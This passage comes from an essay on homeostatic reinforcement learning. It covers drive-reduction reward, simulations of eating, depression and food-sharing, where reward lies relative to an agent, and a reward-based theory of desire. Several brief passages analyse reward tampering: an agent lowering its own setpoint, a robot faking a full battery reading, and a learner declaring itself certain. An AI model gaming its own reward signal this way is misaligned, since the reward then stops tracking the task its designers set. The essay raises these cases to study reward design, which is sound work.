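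The Dead Sea result poses a different problem for the formula. The salt lever had a negative value during training, and multiplying a negative number by any positive $\psi_t$ leaves it negative. If the learned value is −1 and $\psi_t$ rises to 3, the rat should avoid the lever three times as strongly. Zhang and colleagues apply their model to cues for salt that go from repulsive to attractive, so they need more than a positive multiplier. The drive equation changes sign without an extra term. Keramati and Gutkin could have cited this as support for their model, but their 2014 paper doesn't discuss the experiment.

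Later work on dopamine supports a direct effect of need on cues. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, trained male rats to associate a cue with food and then fed them until they were full. The cue then triggered less dopamine release, even before the rats had experienced it with the food again. It made no difference whether they had filled up on the same food or a different one.

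*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports recordings of dopamine neurons while rats tasted salt. The activity fell below baseline in rats with enough sodium and rose in depleted rats, with peaks larger than those for sugar. The drive equation predicts this change of sign, and Duriez and colleagues' model implies the fall when background activity is high enough for a dip to show.

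An agent can also adjust to a new need without fully predicting outcomes. In *Reward Bases* (2024), the learner keeps a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by its current bodily state when it chooses. A lever might have a value of 1 for salt and 0 for sugar. If the weight on salt is negative when the animal has enough sodium and positive when it has too little, the lever becomes attractive as soon as the weight turns positive. Unlike standard temporal-difference learning, the model can reproduce the general pattern of dopamine responses in rats that had eaten their fill of one of two rewards.

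Letting an animal reweight everything it has learned as soon as it gets hungry is a promising compromise for the Dead Sea experiment, but it makes incentive learning harder to explain. An animal that can do this shouldn't need to try a pellet again while hungry before working harder for it.

### Eating without need

Animals and people also eat when they have no deficit, especially if the food is sweet or fatty, but the drive equation gives food a negative reward at the setpoint. An animal that overestimates how nourishing a food is, as Keramati and Gutkin suggest for saccharin, should find it even less rewarding there, because it expects to overshoot by more. If drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, eating one unit of food at the setpoint gives a reward of −1, or −4 if the animal mistakes it for two units.

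To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a term $T$ for palatability, which is zero for ordinary food and positive for very tasty food:

$$r(H,K)=D(H)-D(H+K)+T$$

For a squared drive with one need, adding $T$ has the same effect on the reward for eating as moving the setpoint. Let $x$ be the animal's distance above its setpoint, negative if it is below. The reward for eating food with an effect of $K$ is

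$$x^2-(x+K)^2+T=-2xK-K^2+T$$

Now drop $T$ and raise the setpoint by some amount $s$. The reward becomes $-2xK-K^2+2sK$. The two expressions are equal if $s=T/(2K)$. (The 2014 paper says that this holds when $m/n=1$, but a squared drive requires $n$ to be twice $m$.)

If $T=4$ and $K=1$, the setpoint effectively rises by 4/2 = 2. We can check this by following an animal that starts at its true setpoint and values each unit of food separately:

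| Units above the setpoint before eating | Change in reward from the drive | Palatability | Total reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | −5 | 4 | −1 |

The agent eats two units of food and stops two units above its setpoint. If each portion contained two units of food and tasted equally good, the setpoint would effectively rise by only one unit. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict less overshoot for food that is more nutritious but equally palatable.

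A simulated agent started 50 units below its setpoint. It settled at the setpoint when given ordinary food, but ate more and settled above it when given very palatable food with the same nutritional content. When it could choose between the two, it preferred the palatable food and again settled above the setpoint.

How far an agent overshoots depends heavily on the exponents. If the drive is simply the distance from the setpoint, each extra unit raises it by 1, however much the agent has already eaten. With $T=4$, the agent gets a net reward of 3 from every extra unit and never stops. With $m=3$ and $n=4$, still with $T=4$, each extra unit raises the drive by more than the last, but this increase grows so slowly that the agent stops only at 27 units above its setpoint.

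The extra term also breaks the link between reward and stability. Suppose the agent eats a unit and then burns it off. Its drive ends up where it started, so without discounting the changes in drive cancel and the agent keeps the reward of 4 for palatability. It can therefore gain reward by repeating this cycle, which the theorem ruled out for drive reduction alone. The shift of $T/(2K)$ describes how the agent values one portion at a time, not the best policy over a lifetime.

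There is some evidence for a signal like $T$. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which stimulating opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens made animals eat more fatty food in particular, and others in which drugs that activate dopamine receptors led to eating long after the need for energy was met. These results suggest that something other than need contributes to the value of food. But Keramati and Gutkin don't derive the size of $T$ from them. They add a bonus for tasty food and find that the agent eats more of it, so this finding alone is weak evidence that $T$ explains overeating.

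They also show that the same equation describes an animal that underestimates its internal state by $T/(2K)$, and so eats as if it were hungrier than it is. A bonus for taste, a raised setpoint and a mistaken sense of hunger all produce the same rewards for eating, so measuring how much an animal eats can't distinguish them. $T$ would explain more if somebody estimated it independently, for example from how an opioid blocker changes the value of a single bite, and used it to predict where the animal's weight settles. The prediction about nutritional content would also be a good test, because it needs only two foods that taste the same.

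### Setpoints, settling points and allostasis

If tasty food can effectively raise the setpoint, the body may not have a setpoint for energy at all. According to the settling-point theory, a variable can stay near one level only because the processes that raise and lower it balance there. Suppose that each day an animal takes in 10 units of energy and burns a fifth of its stores. Its stores will settle at 50, where it burns 10. If they fall to 40, it burns only 8, so they grow again. The stores seem regulated even though nothing in the animal compares them with a target of 50.

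Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two accounts are mathematically equivalent. One can define an energy function that is lowest at 50 and treat it as the drive. Their setpoint then summarises the result of the underlying processes, whatever they are.

This can describe an animal in fixed surroundings. But if richer food raises the animal's intake to 12 units a day, its stores settle at 60. An agent with a fixed setpoint of 50 would eat less of the richer food and stay at 50. To reproduce the settling point, we would have to move the setpoint to 60, and we would know that only after working out the balance of intake and expenditure. The accounts therefore differ on what happens when food changes, which is the main thing a theory of obesity has to predict.

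The equivalence is also less general than Keramati and Gutkin suggest. A single variable that settles at one level always has a potential, but several interacting variables may not. If two hormones repeatedly overshoot and spiral in towards their resting levels, they aren't simply moving down the slope of a potential. Often some function still decreases throughout, but it doesn't determine the path the hormones take.

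A more basic difference concerns reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is true of an animal only if its brain computes something like the drive and learns from changes in it. Showing that the animal's weight behaves as if it had a setpoint doesn't establish this, because a scientist can also write down a potential for a lake whose level stays constant, and the lake doesn't learn from it.

In allostasis, the target level itself changes to meet expected demands. In an allostatic account of the rats that expect ethanol, the cue raises their target temperature. The rats are then colder than the new target, so they warm up. In Keramati and Gutkin's account, the target stays at the normal temperature and the rats deliberately overshoot it. Keramati and Gutkin add that allostatic theory doesn't need reward, because the deviation from the target controls behaviour directly.

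The rat's temperature could follow the same course in either case, so recording it won't distinguish them. The two ideas are also compatible. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that letting the setpoint adapt to experience might explain drug tolerance, addiction and obesity. That would make the model more realistic, but also harder to test. Without a separate rule for how the setpoint moves, a researcher can explain almost any stable weight by saying the setpoint moved there.

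### Novelty and company

Animals explore new places and seek each other's company, though neither seems to restore a bodily variable like glucose. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending their theory to rewards like these "remains a key challenge". They also accept that survival is only a means to reproduction, and that parents may sacrifice their own stability for their young.

A defender could propose additional variables, such as a level of company that falls when an animal is alone. The proposal has some basis, since researchers commonly assume that deprivation makes social contact more attractive, as it does food. But a physiologist can measure an animal's glucose without knowing what it likes to eat. If the only evidence that an animal is short of company is that it seeks company, the deficit doesn't explain the seeking.

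This would be especially bad for Keramati and Gutkin, who object to the circularity of saying that animals seek reward and that reward is whatever animals seek. They avoid the circle by defining reward in terms of physiological stability, which can be observed separately. A variable for company would need similar support, perhaps from a brain signal that tracks time alone and predicts how strongly the animal will seek contact.

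The alternative is to accept that some things are rewarding without reducing a deficit. Evolution may have made them rewarding in themselves, and according to *On the origin of the reward function* (2025), the value of such innate rewards only sometimes depends on need. On that view, company could be rewarding in roughly the way tasty food is when we add $T$. Drive reduction would then be one source of reward among several, and a theory of appetite would still have to explain where the others come from.

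### A model of long-term nutrition

Most of the simulations so far cover a few minutes or days and one or two simple choices. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same kind of reward produces realistic eating over longer periods. They trained a simulated four-legged animal using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns what to do. The animal had to walk to its food by controlling eight joints.

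The animal needed two nutrients, which came in red and blue balls. Its reward was proportional to the fall in the squared distance between its nutrient levels and their setpoint, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. In Keramati and Gutkin's notation, this drive has $m=1$ and $n=2$, so a shortage of one nutrient doesn't reduce the reward for eating the other.

Biologists study this kind of eating by measuring how much of each nutrient an animal consumes when it can choose freely, which they call its intake target. They then give it a single food with the wrong balance, so that it has to eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or both. Suppose the target is 10 units of each, and the only food has twice as much red as blue. Three common patterns would give these results (the numbers are only an illustration):

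| Pattern | Red eaten | Blue eaten | Rule |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Closest distance | 12 | 6 | Get as near as possible to the target |
| Equal distance | 13.3 | 6.7 | Make the excess equal to the shortage |
| No interaction | 20 | 10 | Get enough blue, however much red this takes |

After training, Yoshida and colleagues turned off learning and gave the agents foods of various compositions for 8,000 time steps. They kept the same reward function and changed only the metabolism, and the agents showed all three patterns, which biologists have also observed in locusts. If both nutrients ran down at a fixed rate, the agents approximately followed the closest-distance pattern. If an excess of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, they followed the equal-distance pattern. If the body immediately discarded any excess of one nutrient and never ran short of it, the agents regulated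 only the other.

During training, agents short of the blue nutrient learned to eat blue balls. In the test, every ball had the same mixture of nutrients, but agents with the closest-distance metabolism still went for blue balls when they needed blue. If the mixture was mostly red, they ended up with far too much red. They couldn't discover that colour no longer predicted the nutrient because their learning had been switched off.

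The fit is encouraging but qualitative. The researchers chose each metabolism to produce a known pattern, and in the no-interaction case they effectively removed one nutrient from the drive. They also left out sessions in which the agent died. The results show that drive reduction is compatible with all three patterns, but they don't establish that locusts differ because of these metabolic processes.

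In a second set of simulations, more useful for measuring the drive, Yoshida and colleagues kept the metabolism fixed and gave blue up to 16 times as much weight as red. The agents' eating gradually shifted from the closest-distance pattern towards no interaction. In the example above, a weight of 16 would move the best compromise from 12 red and 6 blue to 18 red and 9 blue. Experimenters could therefore use an animal's long-term intake to estimate how much it cares about each nutrient, though they would first have to rule out differences in metabolism.

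### A model of appetite in depression

Some people with depression lose their appetite and others eat more than usual. Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, used the homeostatic model to ask whether a change in interoception could produce both. They multiplied the deviation inside the drive equation by a factor $\eta$:

$$D(H)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_i \eta\,|h_i^*-h_i|^n}$$

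Values of $\eta$ below 1 represent a dulled sense of need, and values above 1 represent an exaggerated one. The agent had a single nutrient with a setpoint of 200 and started at 100, as if it had been fasting. At each step it could eat or do nothing, and its nutrient level gradually declined.

When $\eta$ was low, the agents ate less often, got less reward from each meal and spent more time far from the setpoint. Uchida and colleagues compare this with brain-imaging findings in depressed people who have lost their appetite. They link a high $\eta$, which increased the reward from eating, to depression with increased appetite.

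In another task, the agents could eat a small meal at the bottom of a hill or use energy to climb it for a large one. Exaggerated interoception made them worse at pursuing the large meal. The model can therefore be applied to choices as well as appetite, but Uchida and colleagues didn't fit either simulation to data from patients.

The basic version also shows the limits of model-free learning. The agent stored one value for eating and one for doing nothing, without separate values for being hungry or full, so after reaching 200 it kept eating for a while, until the negative rewards lowered the value of eating. This is a little like the rat that keeps pressing for pellets when it is full, except that the agent could learn only from the act of eating, not separately from the food's taste.

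Interpreting $\eta$ as a sense of need is problematic. With $m=3$, $\eta$ multiplies every drive, and so every reward, by the cube root of $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.3, all rewards shrink to about 67 percent of their former size. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change behaviour, because the agent chooses partly at random and smaller differences in value make its choices more random.

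In Uchida and colleagues' model, a separate parameter, $\beta$, sets how closely choices follow learned values. Since all the values start at zero, an agent with $\eta=0.3$ makes exactly the same choices, on average, as one with normal interoception and a $\beta$ that is 67 percent as large. Someone who watched only what a patient ate couldn't tell a dulled sense of hunger from a tendency to choose more randomly. Recording the reward signal might distinguish them, because only $\eta$ changes the size of the signal for the same meal at the same level of hunger. A task with food and water might also distinguish them, if the patient's sense of hunger was dulled but their sense of thirst was normal.

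## In what sense the reward is internal to the agent

Homeostatic reinforcement learning computes reward from an agent's internal states. It treats the glucose in a hungry rat's blood the same way as the nutrient level in Uchida and colleagues' simulation of depression, which was a number in a computer program. The standard reinforcement learning textbook places reward outside the agent, even when the agent is a rat. This doesn't contradict the theory, because "internal" means something different in each.

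### Where the textbook draws the boundary

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide the agent from its environment according to what the agent can change at will. A robot's control program can choose a voltage for a motor, but it can't choose how far the wheels travel on a slippery floor, so the motor and wheels are part of the environment. The robot's sensors and an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs are also part of the environment.

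Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even though they accept that animals and robots presumably carry it out inside their own bodies. They do so because the computation defines the task, and an agent that could change it at will could swap a hard task for an easy one.

Suppose a homeostatic agent has a food deficit of 10, with $m=3$ and $n=4$ in the drive equation, and can choose its own setpoint. If it lowers the setpoint to its present level, its drive falls from 21.54 to 0 and it earns a reward of 21.54 at once. Eating one unit per step until the deficit is gone would earn only about 15.0 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent could keep lowering the setpoint as its food ran down, and its drive would stay at zero until it starved. The theorem about reward and stability would still hold, but the agent would be stable only relative to a setpoint that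 it had lowered itself.

This matters for a suggestion by Juechems and Summerfield, described by Haas, that people have cognitive setpoints, such as getting married or going to graduate school, as well as bodily ones, and that reward comes from getting closer to them. If so, something must stop people from earning the reward by simply lowering their goals, which means they can't be entirely free to revise even the goals they choose.

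The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of what the agent controls, and the agent can still know how things beyond it work. Sutton and Barto compare the agent to someone who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still can't solve it. Similarly, people can predict when they will be hungry, as Yoshida and colleagues point out, but they can't decide not to be.

An agent can also influence its reward without controlling it. If the battery robot could press a loose wire so that its meter read full, it would get a reward without charging. It would still have to use its motors to press the wire, and the formula that turns the reading into reward would stay the same. The reward would be based on a false reading, much as an animal's reward from saccharin is based on a false estimate of what the food will do.

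The boundary also depends on the task. A driver's actions could be movements of the steering wheel and pedals, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. One robot may contain several agents, and a program that picks destinations can be part of the environment for a program that steers. The conventional boundary of the agent therefore need not match the physical boundary of a robot or an animal, and a reward placed outside the agent may still come from inside the body.

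### An environment inside the body

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues redraw the usual diagram because they consider it "seriously misleading" as a guide to how reward works in animals, a point they credit partly to Sutton and Barto (Barto co-wrote both works). They divide the environment into an external part, the world around the animal, and an internal part, the systems inside the animal but outside the learner.

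When a hungry rat finds a pellet, the pellet is in the external environment. The rat's taste receptors, its glucose sensors and the circuits that combine their signals are in the internal environment, which sends the learner a reward signal. The learner then makes a decision, and the muscles, also in the internal environment, turn it into movement.

Singh and colleagues also separate rewards from reward signals, though the distinction doesn't change the mathematics. In ordinary speech, and in much of neuroscience, a reward is an object or event that an animal comes back for, such as the pellet. In reinforcement learning, "reward" means the signal that the animal's brain produces in response, so the reward is inside the animal.

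The new diagram resolves much of Juechems and Summerfield's puzzle about where animals get their rewards. In the diagram, the internal environment computes the value of an apple from its taste, so the learner still receives its reward from outside itself.

Yoshida and colleagues relate homeostatic reward to intrinsic motivation, such as curiosity, because an agent computes both internally. But if Singh and colleagues are right, an animal computes all its rewards internally. They add that the information behind those rewards comes from both inside and outside the animal. For example, the value of food depends on how full the animal is, and a monkey's enjoyment of a mechanical puzzle depends on the puzzle.

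### Four meanings of "internal"

A reward may be called internal because the regulated variables are inside the agent, as glucose is in an animal's blood and charge is in a robot's battery. It may also be called internal because it depends on the agent's own state, so that a pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one. In a third sense, the agent's own mechanism computes the reward, instead of a trainer supplying it. In a fourth, the learning part of the agent controls the computation and could change the setpoint or the formula at will.

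Homeostatic reward depends on the agent's state by definition, since the internal state is an input to the drive equation. The equation doesn't specify where the variables are or what does the calculating. The battery robot could send its meter reading by radio to a computer in another building, which would calculate the reward and send it back. The robot would learn exactly what it would have learned if it had calculated the reward itself. No agent that fits the textbook convention can control the reward computation, because the convention counts anything the learner controls as part of the learner and puts reward outside it.

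None of these meanings concerns who designed the reward. Yoshida and colleagues say that a homeostatic agent can learn to meet several needs without an externally defined reward system outside its body. This is true of a robot that computes its reward on board, but an engineer still chose the robot's variables, setpoints and exponents, and the robot had no more choice in them than a rat has in its own.

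Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of outside design, with a computer search in place of evolution. Their agents lived on a small grid with two boxes. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. The researchers compared 54,000 reward functions to find the one whose agents ate the most over a lifetime. The reward depended on whether the agent was hungry and whether the boxes were open.

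The best reward function gave a high reward for being full. It also rewarded a hungry agent, by 0.1 or 0.2, for having just opened a box, although opening a box didn't itself feed the agent. In another version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still favoured opening them, so by the time the food appeared, the agent had learned where the boxes were and how to open them. The reward depended on the agent's hunger and helped it to eat, but didn't simply measure how much its hunger had fallen.

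### Glucose, batteries and game scores

The table applies the four meanings to an animal, a robot and two programs. In each case, the reward comes from drive reduction.

| Regulated variable | In the agent's body? | Reward depends on the agent's own state? | Agent's own mechanism computes the reward? | Learner controls the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model is right | No |
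| The battery robot's charge | Yes | Yes | Only if the computation is on board | No |
| "Energy" in a simulation | Only in a simulated body | Yes | Usually the training program does | No |
| A game score with a target | No | Only if the score counts as its state | Usually the game or training program does | No |

The robot's reward depends on its charge only if an engineer uses drive reduction as the reward. Under Riddle's original rule, the robot's charge does not affect the reward, even though the battery is inside its body.

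Sutton and Barto describe a robot that falls between these two. It collects empty cans in an office and can tell only whether its battery is high or low. It receives a reward of 1 for each can, whatever its charge, and 0 for recharging. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3. The robot may learn to go home and recharge, but only because this lets it collect more cans and avoid the penalty.

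If the penalty were zero, the robot would always do better to keep searching than to go home, since it would either find more cans or run out of charge and be recharged by its rescuers. Its reward depends on its internal state only when the battery dies, and whether it keeps its battery charged depends on the size of the penalty the designer chose. In the homeostatic version, charging a depleted battery is rewarding in itself.

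The game score is the hardest case for the theory. Suppose a player has 300 points and a target of 1,000, and the drive is the distance from the target ($m=n=1$). Ten more points reduce the drive from 700 to 690, so the reward is 10, the same as in an ordinary game. Until the score reaches 1,000, a homeostatic agent with a shortage of points gets the same rewards as an ordinary agent that collects them. With $m=3$ and $n=4$ instead, points are more rewarding to a player who has few of them, just as food is more rewarding to a hungry rat.

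The drive equation makes the reward depend on whichever variables the designer has labelled as the agent's own, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. Yoshida and colleagues advise treating the words "internal" and "external" cautiously, because the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define. It may be more useful to ask what a variable does apart from entering the reward. Glucose fuels the animal's cells and charge powers the robot's motors, but a score may have no other effect.

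### Agents with a simulated body

Two simulated agents come closer to having a body in this sense. In Laurencon and colleagues' 2021 model, the internal state changes continuously even if the agent does nothing. If a variable goes outside its limits, either the body corrects it automatically or the agent dies. Too much fatigue also forces the agent to rest, and it can't do anything else while resting.

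The agent senses only how far each internal variable is from its setpoint, so it can have a hunger signal without any measure of how much food is in its body or how much would be ideal. The learner therefore can't inspect the setpoint, let alone change it. For the learner, the body is another part of the environment, because the agent has to learn how its body works just as it learns the layout of its surroundings.

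*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, the 2024 version, places the agent in a square with two resources at fixed locations. The setpoint is 1 for one resource and 2 for the other. The agent starts below both setpoints, but not so far below that it can't move. It can walk, run when it is near a resource, head for a resource, consume it, or rest. Its muscle fatigue depends on how far it has moved without resting, and its sleep fatigue builds up if it goes too long without recovering.

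Like the 2021 agent, it chooses actions that keep its total discounted drive low. If $J^*$ is the lowest total it can expect and $\zeta$ is the combined state of its body and surroundings, then

$$-\ln(\gamma)\,J^*(\zeta)=\min_a\left[d(\zeta,u_a)+\frac{\partial J^*}{\partial\zeta}\cdot f(\zeta,u_a)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the drive, $u_a$ is the effect of action $a$, and $f$ describes how the body and surroundings change in response. The last term is the rate at which the action changes the expected future drive. Walking towards food may slightly raise the present drive because of the effort, but it is worthwhile if it lowers the future drive by more.

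In the 2021 simulations, the agents learned behavior that helped them survive, and in the 2024 simulation, the agent learned to keep its internal state near the setpoints. This shows that the theory can work when the body's state is constantly changing. But all the variables are numbers in a program, and fatigue stops the agent from moving only because the program makes it do so. Yoshida and colleagues also cite work that ran homeostatic reinforcement learning on a real robot, where an empty battery matters without an engineer writing a rule for it.

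### When the need belongs to a partner

The variables in a drive equation don't have to belong to the agent that learns from them. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, gave simulated agents a reward that depended partly on another agent's hunger. They based the setting on experiments in which one of two capuchin monkeys had food and could share it through a mesh.

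In the simplest simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none and can't act. Each has an energy level that is either high or low. At every step, the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy high. An agent with high energy that doesn't get the food has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it gets food. If either agent stays low for ten steps, the run ends.

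Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. One had a reward based only on its own drive. Another had the same reward but could also see the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. In a third version, affective empathy, the Possessor couldn't see the Partner's energy, but its drive included half of the Partner's:

$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The last version had both. Only the two versions with coupled drives learned to keep both agents fed. When the Possessor's reward didn't depend on the Partner's hunger, seeing that the Partner was hungry made no difference.

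The 2025 paper, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gives enough detail to see why. The drive is about 3.00 when energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. From these values we can calculate the average reward for the next step, taking the reward to be simply the fall in drive:

| Energy of Possessor, Partner | Eat, own drive only | Pass, own drive only | Eat, coupled drives | Pass, coupled drives |
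|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High, high | 0 | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| High, low | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Low, high | 2.94 | 0 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Low, low | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 1.47 |

When the Possessor's reward depends only on its own drive, it always does better by eating. It has no reason to keep the Partner from starving, which would end the run. If it eats at every step, its energy stays high and its reward is zero, so it loses nothing when the run stops. When the drives are coupled, it does better by passing the food when the Partner is hungry and the Possessor isn't. A Possessor that could see the Partner's energy learned roughly this, and passed food more selectively than one that couldn't, which passed food often whether or not the Partner needed any.

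Yoshida and Man describe the coupling as a case where a partner's distress affects the agent's own well-being. In the equation, however, the distress affects only the drive. The Possessor's energy doesn't fall because the Partner is hungry, and feeding the Partner can only put that energy at risk. So the reward tracks two needs, the Possessor's at full weight and the Partner's at half. We could call the Partner's hunger part of the Possessor's internal state only in the sense that we could call a game score part of it.

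In these simulations, the program gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level. The 2025 paper adds a version in which the Possessor must infer it. Each agent displays an expression, a set of five numbers that depends on its energy. The Possessor learns to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applies the same method to the Partner's expression. This works because both agents express their energy in the same way.

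The researchers tested this on a line of five positions, where the Possessor had to carry food from one end to the Partner at the other. With coupled drives and a trained method of reading expressions, both agents survived an average of 2,147 to 2,812 steps, depending on the version. Without coupled drives, they lasted about 300 to 370 steps. An agent that started at its setpoint and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the Partner probably got little or no food.

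Coupled agents also did fairly well when the method of reading expressions was random and untrained, lasting between 1,125 and 1,628 steps. The researchers didn't expect this and can't yet explain it. In that version, the reward tracks a number that the Possessor computes from the Partner's expression, and this number doesn't accurately reflect the Partner's need. Feeding the Partner happens to improve the number often enough to keep the Partner alive. The reward is more internal in one way, because the Possessor's own mechanism does more of the computing, but this makes it a less reliable guide to anyone's hunger.

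### Needs for robots and language agents

Recent work extends the idea of internal needs to curiosity, uncertainty and language. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), a paper on how an "embodied mortal agent" might learn language, describes several earlier systems. In one, a simulated version of a robot called Reachy has variables for hunger, thirst and curiosity. It produces made-up two-syllable words, and a caregiver's responses change both its needs and what it associates with each word. Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero used reinforcement learning in a system of this kind to connect made-up words with needs and the objects that satisfy them. How well the robot learned depended on whether the caregiver responded, and how soon.

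When a hungry robot gets food by saying the right word, its reward depends on its own state, but its hunger is again a number in a program. Curiosity is even less like glucose, because it is unclear what would go wrong in the robot's body if its curiosity stayed unsatisfied.

*Interoceptive machine framework* goes further and treats variables such as a system's operational load, or its uncertainty, as things to regulate. These could suit a program that has no body. Uncertainty would be a strange internal state, since it concerns the learner's own estimates rather than a battery or a bloodstream. The learner still couldn't be allowed to set it directly, because then, like the agent that moves its own setpoint, it could earn the reward by declaring itself certain without finding anything out.

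*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* also describes language agents that play *Among Us*, a game in which players move around, kill each other, and discuss whom to vote out. What an agent says can get it removed from the game, so its survival is at stake in a way that Reachy's may not be. But the paper describes no variable, such as hunger or energy level, that the agent has to keep near a setpoint.

### Whether a need requires vulnerability

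According to one view, vulnerability separates a real need from a variable that is only called one. Yoshida and Man say a homeostatic agent has a vulnerable body, meaning its internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. In their words, "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". A starving animal becomes too weak to hunt, and a robot with a flat battery can't drive to its charger. They add that the regulated variables aren't arbitrary, because the agent can't function without them.

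Their own simulations show that an agent can learn from homeostatic reward without being vulnerable in this way. In the simplest one, a Possessor with low energy can eat as easily as one with high energy, and in the one with a line of five positions, hunger doesn't slow it down. Neglect eventually ends the run in both, but nothing gets harder before that. Hunger weakens the agents only in the third simulation, where both can move around a field and one whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it. Each agent there also has a small chance at every step of an accident that leaves it immobile. In all three simulations, coupled agents learned to share food and uncoupled agents didn't.

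Singh and colleagues' box-opening agents are an even clearer example. They were hungry at every step except the one after a meal, but hunger never weakened or killed them, and each lived for a fixed number of steps however little it ate. They still learned from their rewards. Conversely, a car stops when it runs out of petrol but learns nothing. Reward learning uses only the number it receives, which can be the same whether or not a low value does any harm.

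Vulnerability is more convincing as a condition for having a need. If we rename high and low energy "red" and "blue" in the simplest simulation, the Possessor becomes an agent that prefers red, and nothing marks blue as a shortage except the reward and the ten-step rule. A flat battery would stop the real battery robot even if we deleted its reward function. We can therefore identify the robot's need without looking at its reward. Keramati and Gutkin wanted physiology to provide this kind of independent test when they tried to avoid defining reward as whatever animals seek.

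It would also rule out some bad setpoints. If an engineer set the battery robot's setpoint at 10 percent, the robot would earn a reward under the drive equation for running its battery down from 50 percent. The reward would depend on the robot's own state, and its own computer could calculate it, but the robot would be learning to bring itself close to shutting down.

Vulnerability in a simulation is arguably as much a stipulation as hunger, since one line of code stops the agent at −0.7. But unlike a label, that line changes what the agent can do. An agent that falls below −0.7 can no longer fetch its own food and, losing 0.001 per step, has about 300 steps to live unless its partner helps. Whether this counts as damage depends on whether a simulated agent can be damaged at all, which we can't determine from the learning model.

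Vulnerability changes what the agent learns, but not through the formula for reward. If the drive is the squared distance from a setpoint of 0, as on the line of five positions, it rises from about 0.48 to 0.50 as energy falls from −0.69 to −0.71. It rises by almost the same amount between −0.67 and −0.69, so the reward barely changes at the point where the agent becomes helpless. The agent has to learn from what happens afterwards, when its energy keeps falling and it can't stop the fall.

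## What the reward-based theory of desire says about such an agent

The battery robot needs charge as a car needs petrol, but unlike the car, it learns from getting what it needs. Whether this is a desire under the reward-based theory depends on exactly what the theory requires.

### Desire and reward learning

Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), treat intrinsic desires as a natural kind, roughly a category that scientists find useful for explanation and prediction. They describe these desires as brain states that commonly, but not necessarily, cause feelings, shifts of attention and impulses to act. Schroeder had already argued in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that all these effects have one common cause, the reward system. This is a group of dopamine-releasing brain structures whose output drives a form of unconscious learning. He concluded that desire is a matter of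 how this system is organised.

In this theory, "reward" is a technical term for whatever "triggers a specific sort of learning", a definition Pober (2024) quotes from Arpaly and Schroeder in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. In their example, an inexperienced dancer called Juan steps back as his partner approaches, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to step back at the right moment next time. In that case the smile was a reward, although nobody offered it as one.

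Juan has an intrinsic desire for approval, and he probably desires smiles only as instances of approval, not for their own sake. Arpaly and Schroeder call a desire for such an instance a realizer desire. If Juan also wants a taxi to the dance hall, that desire is instrumental, since the taxi is only a means. Arpaly and Schroeder try to explain only intrinsic desires, because they think the other two kinds come from intrinsic desires combined with beliefs.

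Juan still desires approval when he is asleep. This is a standing desire, whereas an occurrent desire is a momentary state that moves him to act. A burst of dopamine is too brief to be a standing desire, so the theory identifies the desire with the lasting organisation that makes such bursts possible. Pober compares this organisation to a light bulb with a switch, which is still there when the light is off. Representing approval flips the switch, and the light is the learning signal.

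### Radioman

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. A simple action-based theory implies that he desires to turn on radios because he is disposed to do so. Quinn thought this was clearly wrong. The reward-based theory avoids the problem because a bare disposition to act involves no reward learning. The robot that follows a programmer's stored route to its charger likewise has only a disposition to act, so the theory does not attribute a desire to it.

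Pober mentions a harder case in a footnote and leaves it for other work. Suppose turning on a radio does produce the right learning signal in Radioman's brain, but everything else stays the same, so he still gets no pleasure from it and has no reason to do it. The reward-based theory now implies that he desires to turn on radios. The robot that learns to dock is very similar to this modified Radioman, so anyone who thinks the theory is wrong about him should doubt that it is right about the robot.

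A defender could reply that, with the learning signal, Radioman would learn where people keep their radios and how to get into locked rooms, while the original Radioman only reacts to radios he happens to come across. I think this makes it more natural to say that he wants the radios on. But the reply relies on his flexible behaviour, which Arpaly and Schroeder regard as an effect of desire rather than desire itself.

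### The argument that a homeostatic agent has desires

We can set out the argument as follows:

1. To desire something intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward.
2. An agent constitutes a thing as a reward if it is so organised that representing that thing contributes to a signal that causes reward learning.
3. In a homeostatic agent, representing a change in the internal state contributes to such a signal.
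4. Therefore, a homeostatic agent has at least one intrinsic desire.

The conclusion follows from the premises, though it doesn't tell us what the agent desires.

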